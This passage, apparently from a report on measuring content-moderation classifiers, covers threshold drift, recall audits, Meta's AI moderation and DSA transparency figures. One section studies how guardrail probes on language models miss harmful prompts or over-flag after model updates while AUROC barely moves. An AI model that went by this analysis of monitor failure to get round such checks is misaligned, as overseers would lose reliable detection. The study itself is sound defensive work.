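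Kezins and colleagues also looked for misses without using any new text. They took the internal states that the harmful statements produced in each classifier, drew a box around them, and calculated the lowest possible score in the box. For every classifier, that score was below both thresholds. This is weaker evidence than the low-scoring statements, because a box around scattered points contains a lot of empty space, and the lowest-scoring point may not correspond to any real message. Where a single box covered all the statements, the result was inevitable, because the box included statements already known to score below the thresholds.

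### A launch decision for an image classifier

OpenAI (2026) published a model card on November 16 for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. It is an image classifier rather than a generative text classifier, but its evaluation raises the same questions. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the document the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free moderation software and was a launch partner, so its praise is not independent.

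The most useful evidence for launching the classifier is a comparison with OpenAI's existing tool. OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images as the old tool with 48% fewer flags, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), which relays the company's announcement. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is the same result expressed as precision. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and the new one flagged 520 with the same number of abusive images among them, precision would rise by a factor of 1.9.

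Two classifiers at arbitrary thresholds differ in both recall and false alarms, so the better one may not be obvious. If both catch about the same number of abusive images, the comparison is fair, and the one with fewer flags is better. But this comparison measures recall only relative to the old tool. Abusive images that both classifiers miss don't affect the results, so an operator still needs a labelled set of abusive images to estimate how many the new classifier misses.

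OpenAI could build such a set because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hotline, helped it train and evaluate the model on material from past cases. ROOST notes that the model card explains why precision can look very different in offline evaluation, which uses stored material, and online evaluation, which uses live traffic.

Differences in prevalence alone can make precision much lower on live traffic than on a stored test set. A classifier that catches 90% of abusive images and flags 1% of the rest has a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is half abusive, but 8.3% on live traffic where one image in 1,000 is abusive. The non-abusive images may also differ. A test set may contain many that closely resemble abuse, which would make the false-positive rate higher offline than online, or too few of the confusing images that real users upload,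 which would make it lower. Precision measured on stored data is therefore not a sound basis for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

Newsroom America reports results from three early partners, which show how much a classifier's apparent performance depends on the measure used. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision at a high threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualized drawings or animations of children, which is recall for one category. None of these measures can replace another, and an operator with a different threshold or different users should expect different values.

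The model card also reports recall by group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of these images, 2.5 to 4 times the miss rates for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%). Overall recall can hide a gap like this. If a tenth of the test images came from a group with 61.3% recall and the rest from groups with 88%, overall recall would be 85.3%.

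Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause. They also note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so part of any fix may be to change how evaluators form the groups. No other developer of such classifiers publishes a model card, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better. According to ROOST, OpenAI's classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children. Requiring a minimum recall for each group would have forced a decision about these gaps before launch, whereas an overall minimum alone could have let them through.

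OpenAI gives the classifier only to organizations that can review what it flags and report it. This requirement protects people from false accusations, but it doesn't cover images that the classifier passes. Unless an operator has some other check, no reviewer will see the 39% of cases that the classifier misses for one group of children. According to the model card, OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video, so a platform that hosts video would need a separate test.

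## Does the chosen threshold still hold after release?

A threshold that passed its test can fail later even if nobody changes it. Unsafe content may become more common, users may start posting in another language or about another subject, the platform may rewrite its policy, or the model behind the classifier may change. Each of these changes affects different measures. A conformal threshold doesn't protect against them, because its guarantee depends on the population staying the same.

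| What changes | Recall and false-positive rate | Precision and false omission rate | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Hold | Move | Holds | Fails |
| Kind of content or language | Can move | Can move | Can move | Can fail |
| Policy | Move, because the correct labels change | Move | Can move | Can fail |
| Model version or prompt | Can move a lot | Can move a lot | May barely move | Can fail |

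Suppose prevalence doubles to 2% on the platform with a million items. The classifier still flags 90% of unsafe items and 5% of safe ones, but it now releases 2,000 unsafe items instead of 1,000. Calibrated scores also become too low, so an item scored at 0.05 now has a 9.6% chance of being unsafe.

A change in the mix of unsafe content can lower recall even if the classifier still catches each kind at the same rate. If it catches 95% of one kind and 70% of another, and the first kind makes up 80% of the unsafe content, recall is 90%. If the two kinds become equally common, recall drops to 82.5%.

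A new policy changes which items are labeled unsafe, so recall can change even if the classifier's scores stay the same. Suppose the platform bans a type of insult that it used to allow. This adds 2,000 unsafe items per million, and the classifier flags only 200 of them. It now catches 9,200 of 12,000 unsafe items instead of 9,000 of 10,000, so recall falls from 90% to 76.7%. If the operator also adds the new rule to the classifier's prompt, the scores change too.

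### A new model under an old threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied how updating a language model affects probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal states while it processes a prompt. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

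The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. The table shows five of the 18 cases. Its ratios are averages over repeated splits of the data, so the first ratio differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall | AUROC |
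|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, one post-training step to the next | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

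The last row is the dangerous case for automatic release because recall halved while AUROC changed by less than half a percentage point. A team monitoring only AUROC could have missed the drop in recall.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that adds the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can move items near the threshold across it. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, which flags 1% of benign items. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 above the new mean, which flags 15% of them.

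Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In their second group of cases, Shire and Kim examined 63 combinations of update and model layer. Assuming a uniform shift in scores, they could reproduce the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of the combinations. When they also allowed for a change in spread, this rose to 90.5%.

The risk depends on the update, though it is hard to tell how much. Most updates in the first group turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions, and the threshold failed in eight of nine cases. In the second group, nearly all the updates started from models that already followed instructions, and the threshold failed in three of nine. Four late post-training steps changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter. But the two groups also differed in prompt format, so the type of update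 may not explain the gap between them.

### What re-setting the threshold repairs

The repair takes little work and no new labels. The operator stores the benign prompts that set the original threshold, scores them again with the new model, and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cases of the first group, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

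Re-setting the threshold on benign prompts cannot certify recall, because benign prompts contain no information about how unsafe ones score. After the worst update, recall was 35.1% with the re-set threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. On a second dataset, the same model's recall fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. Shire and Kim could measure these losses only because they also had labelled harmful prompts.

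Re-setting the threshold may even hurt an operator whose priority is recall. The worst update had raised recall to 79.1% along with the false alarms, and re-setting the threshold lost more than half of that. Such an operator should keep labelled unsafe items too, and check both error rates after every update.

Stored safe items should include difficult ones. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-positive rate by 17% on ordinary benign prompts but more than doubled it on XSTest's safe prompts, which are written to look unsafe.

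When a classifier generates its label, the label-token score depends on the difference between two logits, and an update can shift that difference for every item. If the difference falls by 2 for every item, a threshold of 0.05 behaves as 0.28 did before, and the system releases everything that used to score between 0.05 and 0.28. AUROC would not change, because the items would keep the same ranking.

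The frequency and size of the failures do not carry over to classifiers that generate labels. A probe stays fixed when the model beneath it changes, but updating a model that writes labels changes its internal states and output layer together, which could make its scores more or less stable. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparison because the developers had changed the harm categories as well as the model. Their models also had at most 9 billion parameters. There is some evidence that generated labels are fragile. In *Safety-Flag*, swapping two answer letters changed one model's false-positive rate by 51 percentage points. Resetting the threshold can also be harder with generated labels, because when there are only a few distinct scores, there may be no threshold that gives a rate near the target.

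### Auditing what the system released

Stored items reveal a changed classifier, but they can't reveal changed traffic. For that, someone has to read what the system let through.

In the million-item example, the platform released 941,500 items. Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 3,000 of them and find three unsafe. That is 0.1% of the sample, which implies about 940 misses among all released items. If reviewers have also confirmed 9,000 catches among the flagged items, estimated recall is

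$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 940} \approx 90.5\%$$

The estimate is rough because it rests on only three observed misses. The 95% interval for the share of released items that are unsafe runs from 0.021% to 0.292%, or about 190 to 2,750 misses in total, so recall could be anywhere from about 77% to 98%.

Even if the sample contained no unsafe items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on misses would still be about 940, so the audit would support only the claim that recall is above roughly 90.5%.

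The operator also has to check the figure of 9,000 catches by sampling the flagged items, because nobody reviews them under automatic blocking. Labelling 1,000 of the 58,500 flagged items would put the number of catches between about 7,700 and 10,300, a range that adds little to the uncertainty from the misses.

An audit of this size would often miss a fall in recall. If recall is 90%, the sample contains 3.2 unsafe items on average, and if recall falls to 80%, it contains 6.4. An operator who raises an alarm at seven or more unsafe items would get a false alarm in about 4% of audits and would detect the fall in only 45%. A sample of 30,000 would detect it almost every time. If that sample contained 30 unsafe items, the interval for recall would narrow to 87–93%.

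If the classifier and policy stay the same, samples from repeated audits can be pooled. Ten monthly samples of 3,000 give as much information about average recall as one sample of 30,000, but the pooled estimate could hide a sharp fall in the latest month. Weighted sampling that favours items just below the threshold can also reduce the number of labels needed, as it does before launch.

### Why reports and appeals cannot replace the sample

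User reports are an imperfect audit of a classifier because their number depends on much more than how many items it misses. In November 2026, Meta agreed to let EU users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). Before that, it could take up to 20 clicks, according to the EU technology chief in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). Reports will probably rise when the change takes effect, even if the classifier misses as much as before.

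Some misses go unreported because everyone who sees them approves of them, or because the victim of a scam has not recognized it yet. A platform also counts a user report as a miss only if it agrees with the report. Dupré refers to reporting by *Futurism* that Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse after users had reported them. A platform could record user reports like those as mistaken complaints in its own statistics.

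Appeals are even less useful for estimating recall, because they come from people whose content the platform acted on. They give a lower bound on false alarms and no information about misses. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* puts this at 30% of 165 million internal appeals. The share of all decisions that were wrong could be far lower or higher than 30%.

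In the million-item example, 49,500 of the 58,500 flags are false alarms. If users appeal one in 50 of these false alarms and win every appeal, the platform records 990 reversals. It could then report reversing only 1.7% of its flags, even though 85% of them were wrong.

Using Meta's own data, Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta removed more innocent content, but Davy points out that precision cannot be calculated from appeals because people differ in how readily they appeal.

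Reports and appeals are still useful for deciding what to sample. A sudden rise in reports about one kind of content in one language is a good reason to draw an extra sample of that content in that language.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was introducing more advanced AI systems for moderation. By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to the company's account in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta plans to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year.

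In the *Guardian* on November 25, several unnamed employees criticized the change. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one of them describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. The employees said the AI's trouble with nuance is worst in languages other than English. One also said faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026).

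Meta replied that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. These figures are only relative, so they are compatible with almost any level of performance. Finding 10% more violations means a recall of 55% if human reviewers find 50% of them, and 99% if they find 90%. The reply also leaves unclear whether a "mistake" is a wrongful removal or any wrong decision.

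Meta and its employees could both be right. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but takes three times as many decisions, it makes about 2.6 times as many mistakes in total. An average can also hide a decline in some languages. Suppose 90 of every 100 human mistakes are on English posts. An AI that makes 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in other languages would make 72 mistakes in English and 15 in other languages. The total would be 87, which is 13% fewer overall.

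Meta's published figures are some evidence against a general collapse. Its precision was no worse at the end of June 2026 than in late 2025. Meta reports that nudity and sexual content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

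These prevalence figures cover only content that remained on the platform, so they are closer to a false omission rate than to the share of unsafe content among everything users posted. Either change could come from a shift in what users uploaded, a shift in recall, or both. The figures end before November and combine all languages, so they don't address the employees' main complaint.

To settle whether people or AI are more accurate, Meta would have to have both review the same random sample of live posts, including posts that neither had flagged. Experts who did not know which system had made each decision would then label the sample under the current policy. Meta would need to publish recall and the false-positive rate for each language, with confidence intervals, and state how much time and context the human reviewers had. If humans get 10% of decisions wrong and AI gets 8.7% wrong, Meta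 would need separate samples of about 8,000 decisions each, per language, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The employees' accounts show that something went wrong in particular cases and teams, but not how often, or whether the previous system made fewer mistakes. Finding out would require a random sample of decisions from before and after the change, or Meta's internal error rates by language.

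### What the EU requires platforms to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) should in principle supply some of these numbers, because it requires transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the law does not specify what counts as the correct answer or which data to use.

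A later template answered half of that objection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. Very large platforms first used it to report on July to December 2025. But it requires these figures "for automatically removed content", which makes no sense for recall, because recall also depends on the violations that the system left up. The template gives no instructions for finding those violations. Davy is therefore right that it defines no metrics, although it names precision and recall.

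Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms' first reports under the template. The last column below is a consistency check calculated from the other three. If accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ come from the same set of items, the share of violating items in that set must be

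$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,(1-P)/P}$$

because the errors consist of the misses, $\pi(1-R)$, and the false alarms, $\pi R(1-P)/P$.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
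| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | None possible |

The recall figures cannot be compared. Facebook's 52% fits a set in which violations are rare, as they are in live traffic, while the platforms with recall above 90% seem to have used sets that consist mostly of violations. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy cannot all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 88%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged results from several classifiers, in which case this check does not apply, and other platforms may have done the same. YouTube's 0.15% either is a reporting error or measures one narrow system against all violations on the site.

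TikTok's figure probably isn't recall in the usual sense. Social Media Today reports that, over the same six months, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, with a precision of 97.6%, and both numbers match the table. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) describes the next report's 94.1% as the share of removals that no person reviewed. If the 93.8% has the same denominator, it leaves out every violation that TikTok never found, so a platform that found only one violation in ten would score 100% if it removed all of those without human review.

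Definitions also seem to change between reports. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. The 91.8% figure for the second half more likely reflects a change in how accuracy was calculated than a sudden decline.

The breakdown by language, which would bear directly on the Meta dispute, is patchy. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Outsiders also cannot easily match error rates to decisions. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation but marked none of their individual decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated.

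Independent audits, which the DSA requires for the largest platforms, could do better. Zornetta (2026) considers them one of the DSA's most significant answers to disclosures that outsiders cannot verify. This year's audits and risk assessments are now public (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). An auditor with access to released posts could draw the random sample that the template does not require, but Davy found that earlier audit and risk reports rarely contained metrics of this kind.

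### What should bring reviewers back

An operator should fix the triggers before launch, for the same reason it fixes the pass criterion before the test. The table gives examples for the million-item platform, with 2,000 stored safe items and 500 stored unsafe ones.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or policy | Any change | Keep the old version, or review items by hand, until the new one passes its test |
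| Stored safe items | Flags move from about 100 to below 80 or above 120 | Look for a changed classifier and suspend automatic blocking if flags rose |
| Stored unsafe items | Misses rise from about 50 to above 65 | Suspend automatic release |
| Audit of 3,000 released items | Seven or more unsafe | Review releases by hand while labelling a larger sample |
| Reports about one category or language | A sudden rise | Audit that group within days |
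| Most severe harms | One confirmed miss | Review that category by hand until the cause is known |

If the classifier depends on a model hosted by another company, it should be run on the stored items every day, because the model may change without notice. The items are the same each time, so a change of 20 verdicts is much stronger evidence that the classifier has changed than the same difference between two separate random samples. After a policy change, people have to relabel the stored items before using them again.

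The overall flag rate is easy to monitor but a poor guide to recall. In the example, most flags are false alarms, so a fall in recall from 90% to 50% would reduce the number of flags by only 7%, from 58,500 to 54,500. That drop could be mistaken for an ordinary fluctuation in traffic.

A platform can return only the affected part of its traffic to human review. Suppose it receives a million items a day and the fault is confined to a language that makes up 2% of them. Suspending automatic release for that language sends 20,000 items a day to reviewers. At 400 decisions a day each, that takes 50 people who read the language. By Drecksler's count, TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, about 41% fewer than in October 2024. A platform that no longer employs enough reviewers for the language can only hold the items back or release them unchecked.
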